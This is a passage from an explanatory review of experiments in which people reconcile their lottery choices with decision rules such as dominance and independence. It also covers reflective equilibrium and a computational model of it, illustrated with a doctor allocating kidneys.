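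Effort doesn't explain the dominance results well either. The average loss from choosing the worse lottery, calculated from the prizes and probabilities in the appendix, was 5 cents in the first dominance question, 20 cents in the second, about 43 cents in the third and $1.36 in the fourth. If people had been weighing the gain against the trouble of clicking, they should have corrected the more costly mistakes more often, but they changed their choices in 34%, 33%, 21% and 25% of the conflicts, respectively. The comparison isn't perfect, because the people who still chose the worse lottery when it cost them $1.36 may have been less attentive than average, but there is no sign here that higher stakes led to more repairs.

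Some people may have left a conflict unresolved because they wanted both the rule and the exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler that a person can find a rule convincing in general and still prefer to break it in a particular case, without having to give up the rule or the preference. But participants had read that they should pick only rules that would always be best for them, so someone who took this seriously would drop a rule on finding an exception.

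That leaves the possibility that people did not follow the explanation. They were least likely to resolve conflicts with dominance, independence and branch independence, the three rules whose diagrams use mixtures. For these rules, a participant had to match several coloured circles to lists of prizes and probabilities before she could see what was wrong. For the consistency rule, she only had to notice that she had answered the same question two ways.

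### A simpler screen and a larger sample

Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter experiment online with 500 participants. It tested only independence and its control, using the same three pairs of lottery choices as the laboratory experiment. They expected online participants to be less attentive, so they replaced the clickable screen with two questions. Participants first said whether they still wanted to keep the rule, then whether they wanted their original lottery choices or those that followed from the rule. Those who wanted choices that followed from the rule selected one of the pairs of choices that satisfied it.

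This removed the effortless option, since people who wanted to leave the conflict now had to answer both questions. They did so about as often as before:

| Outcome | Independence, laboratory | Independence, online | Control, laboratory | Control, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit | 34% | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| Dropped the rule | 16% | 24% | 28% | 22% |
| Left the conflict | 47% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
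| Other | 3% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

More people picked independence (75%) than its opposite, the control rule (25%). But online participants who picked a rule and then broke it resolved the conflict in much the same way for both rules. There were 471 conflicts for independence and 216 for the control, enough to reveal a large difference. So the 31% who changed their choices to fit independence provide no evidence that they found the rule convincing, because a similar share changed their choices to fit its opposite.

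Participants also took a ten-question version of the *cognitive reflection test*, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those with above-average scores were less inclined to side with independence. Among them, 27% changed their lottery choices to fit independence and 30% dropped the rule. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices and 17% dropped the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that low scorers may have a stronger preference for following the rule. People who changed their choices to fit it made their first click after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for those who dropped it, and quick decisions often indicate strong preferences. People may also use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant reported switching all the inconsistent choices to follow the rule and wrote that they were "the ones that troubled me most".

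Low scorers may also have deferred to the rule because it looked official. If so, they should have deferred to the control rule as well, but Nielsen and Rehbeck found no relationship between test scores and how people resolved conflicts with the control. As they say, these are correlations, and they don't settle which explanation is right.

### A reanalysis rule by rule

Other researchers have often cited the experiment as general evidence that people regard their violations of the rules as mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 works that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it this way or to motivate a study of such mistakes. They then checked whether the result holds for each rule.

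Running the original code on the original data reproduced the published numbers. But the original analysis treated every conflict as a separate observation, even when several came from the same person, and gave more weight to rules with more questions. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated a repair rate for each person and rule. Someone who broke the dominance rule in four questions and changed her choice in one of them has a repair rate of 25%, and counts once for that rule instead of four times.

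With this measure, people still changed their choices more often to fit the ordinary rules than to fit the controls. But when Bayle and colleagues tested each rule separately, the difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. With the original method, it was also significant for branch independence.

The other four results are mixed. People changed their choices to fit branch independence in 55% of conflicts and to fit its control in 25%. For consistency, the figures were 79% and 43%. Both gaps are large, but there were only eight and seven conflicts with the controls, respectively, which is too few to show much. Independence had a gap of ten points in the laboratory and none online. For dominance, people changed their choices less often to fit the rule (29%) than to fit its control (44%), though the control had only 16 conflicts.

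The transitivity result is also weaker than it looks. Of its 41 conflicts, 32 came from a list of choices between one gamble and sure amounts rising from $14 to $16.50. Someone who takes $15 over the gamble but then prefers the gamble to $15.50 has contradicted herself, assuming she prefers more money to less, and can easily see it. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not use this list for the control rule, because they could not explain how to make the answers completely intransitive. The transitivity conflicts were therefore mostly easy to fix, and the control rule had no conflicts of this kind. In the nine remaining transitivity conflicts, which involved ordinary cycles of three lotteries, people changed their choices five times. Nobody changed their choices to fit the control rule in any of its 22 conflicts, so the difference is in the same direction, but it rests on very few cases.

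### A new test of independence of irrelevant alternatives

Bayle and colleagues then collected new data on independence of irrelevant alternatives, because enough people had picked and broken both this rule and its control to allow a comparison. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 451 people in the United States through an online platform in March 2025.

Bayle and colleagues also varied the lottery prizes so that each conflict had its own pair of choices. In the original experiment, participants chose once between the $6 lottery and the $10 lottery, and the software compared that choice with four choices from sets of three. A person could therefore see several conflicts involving the same answer, and it was unclear which answer she should change.

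In the new sample, 78% picked the rule and 51% picked its control, compared with 83% and 12% in the laboratory. Under the control rule, if people choose black from three lotteries, the software gives them another lottery instead of black when only two are left. It is hard to see why half the participants would want this, so many of them probably did not understand the rules or were not paying much attention. The 78% who picked the ordinary rule must include some of these people.

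The average repair rate was 21% for people who had picked and broken the rule, and 7% for those who had picked and broken its control. The difference is statistically significant, so this part of the original finding was replicated in a new sample. However, the corresponding rates in the laboratory data were much higher for the rule, at 71%, and somewhat higher for its control, at 17%. Online, people left about four fifths of the lottery choices that broke the rule uncorrected, with or without dropping the rule.

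Bayle and colleagues suggest that online participants are less attentive and that the original laboratory result may have been somewhat inflated. The gap between the number of people who picked the rule and the number who picked its control shrank more than in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment on independence, so moving online may not explain the whole decline.

### Rejecting a rule or failing to see the violation

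People did not repair their violations of the other rules more often than violations of the controls, perhaps because they rejected the rules once they saw what following them would involve. Bayle and colleagues favour this explanation in the case of independence. It fits the experiments by Slovic and Tversky and by Humphrey and Kruse, in which many people kept violating independence after reading an argument for it.

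The repairs fit it less well. People could drop a rule they rejected with one click, but in the laboratory they dropped independence in only 16% of conflicts and left both the rule and their choices alone in 47%. One question was a small-stakes version of Allais's other problem, with prizes of $10 and $13.50. Of the 37 people who had picked independence and broken it here, 11 took Savage's side by changing their lottery choices, four took Allais's by dropping the rule, 21 left the conflict in place and one changed something else.

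The other explanation that Bayle and colleagues discuss is complexity. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives apply to whole lotteries, and a person can check them without doing any arithmetic. Dominance, independence and branch independence require combining or comparing probabilities. People may agree with such a rule in the abstract but be unable to see that they have broken it, even when the rule and their choices are next to each other. If so, showing people their conflicts will help only when the rule is simple enough to check.

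Violation rates partly support this. People violated dominance and independence most often, and transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives least often. But they violated consistency, the simplest rule, more often than branch independence. Bayle and colleagues also point out that the lotteries differed in ways unrelated to the rules. In the questions about cycles of three lotteries, one option was clearly better than the others, so most violations were probably slips, which are easy to recognise and correct. In the consistency questions, the options were close in value, so a violation could reflect real difficulty in choosing.

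Both explanations are probably right for different rules and different people. For dominance, it is much more plausible that people failed to see the violation, because the lottery they preferred was worse on some tickets and better on none. For independence, the online data contain signs of both. People who did better on questions about how the experiment worked were less likely to leave a conflict unresolved than to drop the rule, which suggests that some of the remaining conflicts came from confusion. But people with high cognitive reflection scores dropped independence about as often as they changed their choices to fit it, and confusion is less likely to explain their decisions.

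Experimenters could distinguish these cases by using the reconciliation screen to test whether people understand the rule before asking them to resolve the conflict. For example, they could show two new lotteries and ask which choice follows from the rule. Someone who answers correctly and then keeps her original choices probably disagrees with the rule. If she can't answer, she needs a clearer explanation, such as the table of tickets for the dominance question, before experimenters can treat her decision to leave the conflict as an opinion about the rule.

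## Grouped revisions, revisions without a conflict and plain second looks

In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their lottery choices. Herweg and colleagues ran the same three stages, but with different rules, lotteries and a different reconciliation screen, with 349 people, mainly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn in November 2022. Most of the violations they could interpret looked deliberate.

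### What they changed

| Feature | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on offer | Six ordinary, six control, six meaningless | Four ordinary |
| Name for a rule | "Rule" | "Choice assistant" |
| Lottery display | Prizes and their chances | For most people, also which numbers win each prize |
| Who could revise | People who had picked a rule and broken it | Everyone, for every rule |
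| Covered by one revision | One conflict | All the choices under one rule |
| Wording | The choices are inconsistent with the rule | What the person chose and what the assistant would have chosen |

The four rules were dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. Herweg and colleagues left out the control rules so that the ordinary ones would not look better by contrast. The instructions still created a similar contrast by describing one assistant that participants might want to use and another that they might not. The new name was meant to sound less like an order, partly because Germans have a reputation for sticking to rules.

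Each rule came up in two sets of lottery questions. With *grouped revisions*, a participant sees her choices from both sets together and decides once whether she wants the rule. If she broke the rule both times, that may be a sign that she doesn't want it.

Herweg and colleagues also offered *placebo revisions*, in which people could revise their answers even if nothing was in conflict. This group included people who had broken a rule they had not picked. Nielsen and Rehbeck never asked such people to reconsider.

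### A worse lottery that may still appeal

Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that might give people a reason to break a rule. In one dominance question, the computer draws a number from 1 to 100, which determines what each lottery pays:

| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. L1 also gives a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for L2, so L1 dominates.

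But someone who takes L1 and sees the number 90 gets nothing and knows that L2 would have paid €30. With L2, the most she can miss out on is €21. Suppose first that regret is proportional to the money missed:

```
L1:   0.18 × 9  + 0.20 × 30  =  7.62
L2:   0.20 × 21 + 0.42 × 9   =  7.98
```

L1 causes less regret on average, and the difference of 36 cents is also its advantage in average payoff. Now suppose that regret grows with the square of the money missed, so that large misses hurt disproportionately:

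```
L1:   0.18 × 81  + 0.20 × 900  =  194.6
L2:   0.20 × 441 + 0.42 × 81   =  122.2
```

L2 now causes much less regret, and a person might accept a slightly lower average payoff for that. In a 1992 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 42% of 90 participants chose L2 in a version with smaller prizes. Researchers disagree about whether avoiding regret is a rational motive.

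People may also choose L2 by mistake, because the table of tickets makes dominance harder to see here. Each lottery is better on some ticket numbers, whereas in Nielsen and Rehbeck's question the table makes dominance obvious.

Regret can also lead people to break the consistency rule, which in this experiment covers lotteries with the same prizes and chances on different numbers. One lottery pays €33 on 1–45, another pays €33 on 46–90, and the alternative to each pays €21 on 1–45 and 91–100. Someone who takes the alternative can end up with €12 less than the first lottery would have paid, or €33 less than the second would have paid. She might therefore prefer the alternative to the first lottery but the second lottery to the alternative.

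### Who wanted an assistant

In an earlier version of the article, from 2024, Herweg and colleagues present the first stage as a question of delegation. They ask whether people who break the rules would prefer to hand their choices to someone who follows them.

Of the 237 people who later saw which numbers won each prize, 83% wanted the dominance assistant to choose for them, compared with 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had picked the same four rules 82–90% of the time.

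People were no more likely to follow a rule when they had picked the assistant that used it. They broke 41% of the rules they had picked and 39% of those they had not. Declining an assistant also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its rule, because here too the instructions advised people to pick only what would be best for them in every case.

### Mistake, intention or neither

Herweg and colleagues classify each person's answers under each rule by whether she broke it at first, whether she wants it at the end and whether her final choices break it:

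| Broke the rule at first | Wants the rule at the end | Breaks it at the end | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | No | No violation |
| Yes | Yes | No | Mistake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Intentional violation |
| Any other combination | | | Unclear |

The unclear class includes people who repaired their choices but did not want the rule, and people who wanted the rule but still broke it at the end. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

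| Rule | Broke it at first, of 237 | Intentional | Mistake | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 124 | 34 | 41 | 49 |
| Transitivity | 67 | 30 | 11 | 26 |
| Consistency | 94 | 45 | 15 | 34 |
| Branch independence | 95 | 58 | 6 | 31 |
| Total | 380 | 167 | 73 | 140 |

Of the 240 violations with a clear interpretation, 70% were intentional. Of all 380 violations, 44% were intentional, 19% were mistakes and 37% were unclear.

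In another 568 cases, people had followed the rule from the start, and only seven of these ended in a violation. Benjamin and colleagues similarly found that people rarely changed answers that already matched. If people had been revising at random, more of them would have moved from following a rule to breaking it.

Herweg and colleagues also classify each person across all the rules, which they could do for 107 of the 237. Of those 107, 24% never broke a rule, 24% treated every violation as a mistake, and 52% treated every violation as intentional. The other 130 people either had an unclear result for at least one rule or treated one violation as a mistake and another as intentional. The 52% is therefore 55 people, or 23% of all 237.

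The classification makes it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A participant who breaks a rule she had not picked, and then changes nothing, counts as having broken it intentionally. If she had picked the rule and changes nothing, her case is unclear. Her violation counts as a mistake only if she changes a lottery choice, which requires clicking a "Make Changes" button to open another screen. A tired participant who changes nothing can therefore add to the count of intentional violations but not to the count of mistakes.

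Herweg and colleagues respond to this problem by pointing out that in 29% of the intentional cases, people had changed their minds about the rule, which takes some effort. But in the other 71%, people had declined the rule from the start, so doing nothing would have been enough.

Counting only people who had picked the rule at first, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each rule. The share falls from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 91% to 62.5% for branch independence, and from about three quarters to a little under half for transitivity and consistency. Excluding people who declined a rule removes those most likely to reject it, but including them treats their inaction as a considered decision.

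### Three ways to show the same lotteries

If people break rules to avoid regret, they should do so more often when they can easily see what they might miss. Herweg and colleagues tested this by showing 122 people the lotteries in a table like the one for L1 and L2. Another 115 saw a list of each prize with its winning numbers and its probability, which gave the same information but made comparison harder. Earlier experiments had found fewer signs of regret with such lists, but here the two groups did not differ systematically in their violations or revisions.

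The remaining 112 people saw only prizes and chances, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment:

| Rule | Broke it, numbers shown | Broke it, numbers hidden | Intentional, numbers shown | Intentional, numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 52% | 0% | 45% | – |
| Transitivity | 28% | 45% | 73% | 83% |
| Consistency | 40% | 27% | 75% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 47% | 91% | 87% |

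The intentional shares are percentages of the violations with a clear interpretation.

Nobody broke dominance when the numbers were hidden, because L1 and L2 then differed only in their chance of €9 (42% versus 38%). The display therefore had a large effect on whether people broke this rule, but it hardly changed the share of intentional violations for the other three rules.

Herweg and colleagues take this as a sign that their main result is robust. The finding also makes regret a less likely explanation, since people who can't see how the prizes line up have little reason to anticipate regret over a particular number.

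The consistency result is especially odd because, with the numbers hidden, the two consistency questions in each pair were identical. About 27% of people still answered at least one pair inconsistently, and most of the clear cases counted as intentional. It is hard to think of a principle behind such answers. These people were probably close to indifferent and, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, had no way to record a tie. Keeping both answers and declining the rule doesn't show that they wanted to be inconsistent.

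### Which changes made the difference

The people who saw only prizes and chances allow the closest comparison with the earlier experiment. In the 2024 version, Herweg and colleagues apply Nielsen and Rehbeck's way of counting to this group, looking only at conflicts with rules that people had picked. Without dominance, which nobody in this group broke, the results for the same three rules are:

| Outcome | Nielsen and Rehbeck, 115 conflicts | Herweg and colleagues, 95 conflicts |
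|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 70% | 11% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 2% | 36% |
| Left the conflict | 20% | 52% |
| Other | 9% | 2% |

The counting method and the lottery display can't explain this gap, because both are the same in the two columns. Fewer people picked each rule in Bonn, but that can't explain the gap either. If only the more convinced people picked a rule there, they should have been more willing to change their choices to fit it.

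Differences in the lottery questions probably explain part of the gap for transitivity. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's transitivity conflicts came from the list of sure amounts, where they were easy to correct. In Bonn, all 42 conflicts were cycles of three lotteries, and nobody changed their choices to fit the rule in any of them.

Grouping may also affect how people resolve conflicts. Someone who has broken a rule twice can resolve both conflicts by dropping the rule once, while repairing her choices takes at least two changes. On separate screens she would have to drop the rule twice, so grouping makes dropping it easier relative to changing her choices. It also gives her more evidence about what she tends to choose. These two effects have different implications for the design of a reconciliation screen, but the experiment cannot separate them.

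The remaining differences are the missing control rules, the new name, the more neutral wording and the offer of revisions without a conflict. The participants were also in another country and read the instructions in German. The pictures explaining consistency and branch independence were new, but the one for transitivity was the same in both experiments. Any of these differences could have contributed. To find out which did, researchers would have to change one feature at a time and assign people to the versions at random.

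Herweg and colleagues also apply their own classification to Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. Even if everyone who broke a rule they hadn't picked did so intentionally, about two thirds of the clear violations would still be mistakes. They see the two experiments as complementary and suspect that the differences in design had a considerable effect.

### Looking again without an explanation

Some people might correct their choices without seeing a rule or a conflict. Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, tested this with a shopping task in which every choice had a measurable value. Participants had a budget for buying a fixed amount of petrol and kept what they didn't spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price but not the price per litre, so participants had to estimate which offer was cheapest.

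Some sets of offers contained a decoy, like the $7 lottery in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Suppose one offer is 40 litres of petrol for €60 and another is 50 litres for €74, which is slightly cheaper per litre (€1.48 against €1.50). A third offer of 38 litres for €62 is a decoy, because the first offer gives more petrol for less money. Adding the decoy can lead people to choose the first offer instead of the second.

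Gaudeul and Crosetto gave participants an incentive to choose quickly, then let them revise their choice over 20 seconds while software recorded when they switched. They ran the task with 111 people, mostly university students, and then ran a second experiment with 198 people from the general population.

In both experiments, the decoy's effect was strong in the first few seconds and then declined. By the end, it had disappeared in one experiment and fallen to about a third of its peak in the other. The decline came partly from people changing their minds and partly from differences in when people first chose. Those who chose quickly tended to be swayed by the decoy, while those who chose later were less affected, so the average effect fell as their choices came in.

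The decoy's effect remained large when the two serious offers cost the same per litre. People then lost no money by following the decoy, so they had nothing to correct. A second look is therefore least likely to remove a conflict when the person is indifferent between the options, which is also when the conflict matters least.

Gaudeul and Crosetto could tell whether the revisions were improvements because the best offer is known, which is impossible with lotteries that people choose by taste. This also limits the result, since a little more time lets someone comparing petrol prices work out the answer but may leave a person comparing two flats no surer. The experiment also deliberately hurried the first choices, so it shows that people correct hasty choices, but the finding may apply less to choices they have already considered.

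Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, applied the idea to choices between risky options by letting people revise their initial choices in an experiment that ran in August and September 2019. Breig and Feldman (2019) explain in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions* that people often choose differently when they face the same options more than once. If this randomness comes from mistakes, it could make people much worse off, so Breig and Feldman wanted to know when people make mistakes and when they correct them.

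In some studies, people revise their choices or answer the same questions over several rounds. According to Herweg and colleagues, these studies generally find that choices move closer to expected utility theory, although nobody explains the theory's rules to the participants. Some of the repairs in experiments with a reconciliation screen might therefore have happened even if nobody had pointed out the conflict. To measure how many, an experimenter could show half the participants their old answers with the conflict pointed out and the other half their old answers without comment. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

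Someone can improve on her first choice even if it wasn't a mistake. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes from choices that are merely *improvable*. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and aims, but unlimited ability to work out the best option, would choose differently. A shortcut that saves enough effort can be sensible even if the resulting choice is improvable. In the petrol task, quickly picking the offer that clearly beats the decoy may be such a shortcut.

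Bernheim and colleagues found, in experiments with more than 4,000 people, that low confidence in a choice often doesn't mean people think they could have chosen better. Some were unsure whether their lottery would pay out, and others were nearly indifferent between the options. So a system that can't ask people to look at everything twice, and asks only about choices they feel unsure of, might ask about some they don't think they could improve.

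## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure, and its formal model

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could keep or drop a rule but not rewrite it, whereas moral philosophers often rewrite theirs. One philosopher proposes a principle, another thinks of a case where it gives a terrible answer, and the first either amends the principle or accepts the answer. This method is called *reflective equilibrium*, after the state it aims at, in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together once she has adjusted each to the other.

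In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who asked how anyone can justify a rule of inference. He answered that people adjust the rules and the particular inferences they accept to fit each other. John Rawls gave the method its name and used it in ethics to defend his theory of justice.

### What a person may adjust

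Rawls starts from *considered judgements*, which a person makes when she knows the relevant facts, is calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he would also discard hesitant judgements. Joseph Raz objected that this throws away part of what the method should describe. The encyclopedia's example is someone with far-right views who feels a faint pull towards equality. If he discards that judgement at the start, he never finds out whether a good principle would have supported it. A preference tool that deleted hesitant answers before looking for conflicts would run the same risk.

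In the *narrow* version of the method, the person looks for principles that match her initial judgements and makes only minor corrections to those judgements. Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured the *wide* version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and *background theories* about such things as psychology, economics or what a person is. Ideally she would consider every principle and every argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this, so he compared his theory with only a few well-known alternatives.

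Daniels added that background theories should have some support of their own. Suppose someone thinks that nobody should be very badly off, and defends this with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices. If she believes the theory only because she thinks nobody should be very badly off, it gives her view no additional support.

The person can revise any of these elements. Rawls called even firm convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is wrong, "provisional fixed points". When a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person keeps whichever they find more convincing.

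### Two rounds with one principle

Suppose a doctor is working out who should get a kidney when two patients need it. She thinks a patient who would gain 20 years of life should come before one who would gain 5. She also thinks a nurse from her own ward, who would gain 8 years, should come before a stranger who would gain 15. In each pair, both patients have waited equally long.

She tries the principle that the kidney always goes to whoever would gain the most years of life. It fits her first judgement but conflicts with her second. The only reason she can find for putting the nurse first is that she knows the nurse. She has read that people tend to favour members of their own group, and she would object if a doctor elsewhere put an acquaintance first. So she keeps the principle and reverses her second judgement. The claim that people tend to favour their own group is a background theory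 that passes Daniels's test, because the evidence for it does not depend on her views about allocating kidneys.

Then she thinks of another pair. One patient would gain 21 years and joined the waiting list last week. The other would gain 20 years and has waited seven years. Under her principle, the newcomer gets the kidney, but she is sure it should go to the other patient. She knows neither of them and can't find anything wrong with her judgement, so this time she changes the principle. The kidney will now go to the patient who would gain more years, unless the difference is less than two years, in which case it will go to the one who has waited longer. The new principle gives the same answers as before in the first two cases.

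Rawls made the same kind of change on a larger scale. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) retells the example. A principle that seems plausible at first, that the will of the majority is just, conflicts with the judgement that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience. Rawls kept the judgement and put basic liberties above majority rule.

The doctor's new principle has a problem that she hasn't noticed. Take three patients:

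| Patient | Years gained | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 7 |
| B | 21.5 | 4 |
| C | 23 | 1 |

A comes before B and B before C, because in each pair the difference in years gained is small and the patient who has waited longer goes first. But C comes before A, because C would gain three more years than A, so the principle that resolved one conflict has produced a cycle. She could replace it with a rule that gives one point for each year gained and 0.2 for each year waited. That rule still puts the patient who has waited seven years ahead of the newcomer, by 21.4 points to 21, and it can't produce a cycle because each patient has a single score. It ranks these three patients C, B, A, so she has to decide whether she can accept that ranking too.

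### The model

Critics have complained that words like "fit" and "adjust" are too vague to act on. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) respond with a model that a computer can run. The model covers narrow reflective equilibrium, although they say that background theories can be added as extra links between sentences.

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, including the negation of each, and a list of valid arguments that determines which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, which may be particular judgements or general principles. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments can still together imply a contradiction. Her *theory* is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and it must be fully consistent.

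Here is the doctor's position at the start of the second round, with only her original principle in the pool:

| Sentence | Her commitment |
|---|---|
| Years: the kidney always goes to whoever would gain the most years | None yet |
| Case 1: 20 years comes before 5 | Accepts |
| Case 2: the stranger comes before the nurse | Accepts |
| Case 3: the newcomer comes before the patient who has waited | Rejects |

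Years implies all three cases, so rejecting case 3 implies rejecting Years.

Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is. *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments, *systematicity* how few principles the theory needs for what it implies, and *faithfulness* how many of the initial commitments survive:

```
account        = 1 − (mismatch / n)²
systematicity  = 1 − ((principles − 1) / sentences implied)²
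faithfulness   = 1 − (initial commitments lost or reversed / n)²
```

Here n is the number of sentences, not counting negations, so n is 4. The appendix *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, from a later report on the model, defines how the mismatch is calculated. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each sentence that the theory implies but the person has no view on adds 0.3. The total score is a weighted average of the three measures. Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples.

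The program alternates between picking the theory with the highest total score given the current commitments and picking the commitments with the highest total score given that theory. If several options tie, it keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. It stops when neither step changes anything, which eventually happens because the score never falls and the number of combinations is finite.

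### Running it on the doctor's judgements

For the first step, these are three of the theories the program compares:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.89 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Case 1 alone | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Her three judgements, each as a principle | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Years has a mismatch of 1.3, because it contradicts her on case 3 and she has no view yet on the principle itself. Its account score is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.89. It ranks first because it matches two of her three judgements with one principle.

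In the next step, the program holds Years fixed and looks for better commitments:

| What happens to her commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept Years, reverse case 3 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| Accept Years, withdraw case 3 | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Accept Years, keep case 3 | 0.938 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Change nothing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |

The program reverses her judgment on case 3, so the newcomer gets the kidney. Another pass changes nothing, so the program stops. No other combination of theory and commitments has a higher total, and the theory now implies all of her commitments and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues call a state that meets both conditions a *full* reflective equilibrium.

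Reversing a judgment scores only 0.002 higher than withdrawing it. The model deducts the same amount for faithfulness in either case, then deducts a little for account if she has no view on something the theory implies. Many people would regard "I take that back" as a much smaller step than "I now think the opposite", but the score doesn't reflect this difference.

The result also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.20 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness, the program would still choose Years, but keeping her judgement about case 3 would score 0.988 and reversing it 0.984. The best state would then contain both the principle and a judgement that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues don't count such a state as an equilibrium, because they require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

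Suppose the pool also contains the points rule, which implies her judgements in all three cases and contradicts Years. The program chooses this rule immediately, adds it to her commitments together with the rejection of Years, and stops with a total of 1, the highest possible under any weights. She keeps all her judgements. In the first run, she lost her judgement about case 3 only because the pool contained no principle that allowed it.

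This makes the model look better at finding principles than it is. The model counts principles but ignores how complicated each one is, so a rule with a strange exception for every awkward case would do as well as the points rule. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving such principles out of the pool, so someone must judge them beforehand. Another flaw, described in the appendix *Trivial Endpoints*, is that all theories with a single principle get the same systematicity, however little they cover. That is why "case 1 alone" scores 1 in the table above.

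The model can also change judgements that were never in conflict. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five verdicts that are consistent with each other. One principle implies three of them but contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does the same with a different three. The program adopts one of the principles, keeps the three verdicts that follow from it, reverses the one it contradicts and drops the fifth, which the principle neither supports nor contradicts. A system that only checked for conflicts would have left all five unchanged. The program's result is tidier, but someone whose preferences are consistent and only slightly untidy may see no reason to give up two of them.

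### Does the procedure find the best state?

The program can get stuck because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points in a pool of seven sentences. It reached a state with the highest possible total 95% of the time, and three quarters of those states were full equilibria. When they instead varied the weights at random in their four examples, the figures were 88% and 65%.

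Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model much more widely. As their *Introduction* describes, they ran 576,000 set-ups, with pools of six to nine sentences, random arguments and 36 combinations of weights. They also tried a linear version, which doesn't square the mismatches, and a *local* search, which can change the person's view on only one sentence per step. The chapters *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Full RE States* give these results:

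| Version | End points with the highest possible total | Best states that the procedure reaches | End points that are full equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% | 9% |
| Linear | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Original, local search | 33% | 27% | 5% |
| Linear, local search | 45% | 14% | 20% |

Full equilibria are much rarer here than in the first simulations, where they made up about 71% of all end points. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over many weights, including ones that nobody would choose for a real application. In the linear version, every best state is a full equilibrium if account has more weight than faithfulness. The doctor's case switches at the same point even though it uses squares. Freivogel and Cacean conclude that the results depend too much on the set-up to say in general which version is best.

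The local search most closely resembles what a person does on a reconciliation screen, where she looks at one conflict and changes one answer. It fails to reach the best state more than half the time, and does worse as the number of sentences grows. Unlike the search, a person can see that two changes would help together when neither would alone, but a screen that shows one judgement at a time makes this harder.

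The same starting point can also lead to several end points. Freivogel and Cacean's totals for the original version average about five best states and three end points per set-up, though a few set-ups with very many ties could have raised these averages considerably.

### Do people end up agreeing?

A second doctor might agree with the first about cases 1 and 2 but give the kidney in case 3 to the newcomer. If Years is the only principle in the pool, both doctors end up with identical commitments. If the pool also contains the points rule, each finds a principle that fits all her judgements. At first they disagreed only about case 3, but now they also disagree about Years and the points rule. Thinking systematically has widened their disagreement, although it has also clarified what they disagree about.

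Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model to study groups. They guaranteed that every individual would reach an equilibrium and put many constraints on how people deliberate, but communities still had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of equilibria. A tool that helps one person with her own preferences doesn't need this agreement, since two people can reasonably want different flats. The result matters more if the designer hoped that reflection would lead everyone to the same principles.

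### Is coherence worth having?

A doctor who believes that colleagues should always come first, and who decides every case that way, scores a perfect 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness before the program has done anything. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath make the point with a more extreme example, someone sincerely convinced that killing at random is morally required. The usual reply is that such a view would not survive wide reflective equilibrium, which also considers rival principles and background theories, though it might if the person is stubborn enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a comparison with a scientist so committed to creationism that he reaches unreasonable findings while apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison seems right as a defence of the method, but other scientists can check his work, while a person alone with a preference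 tool may never meet an objection.

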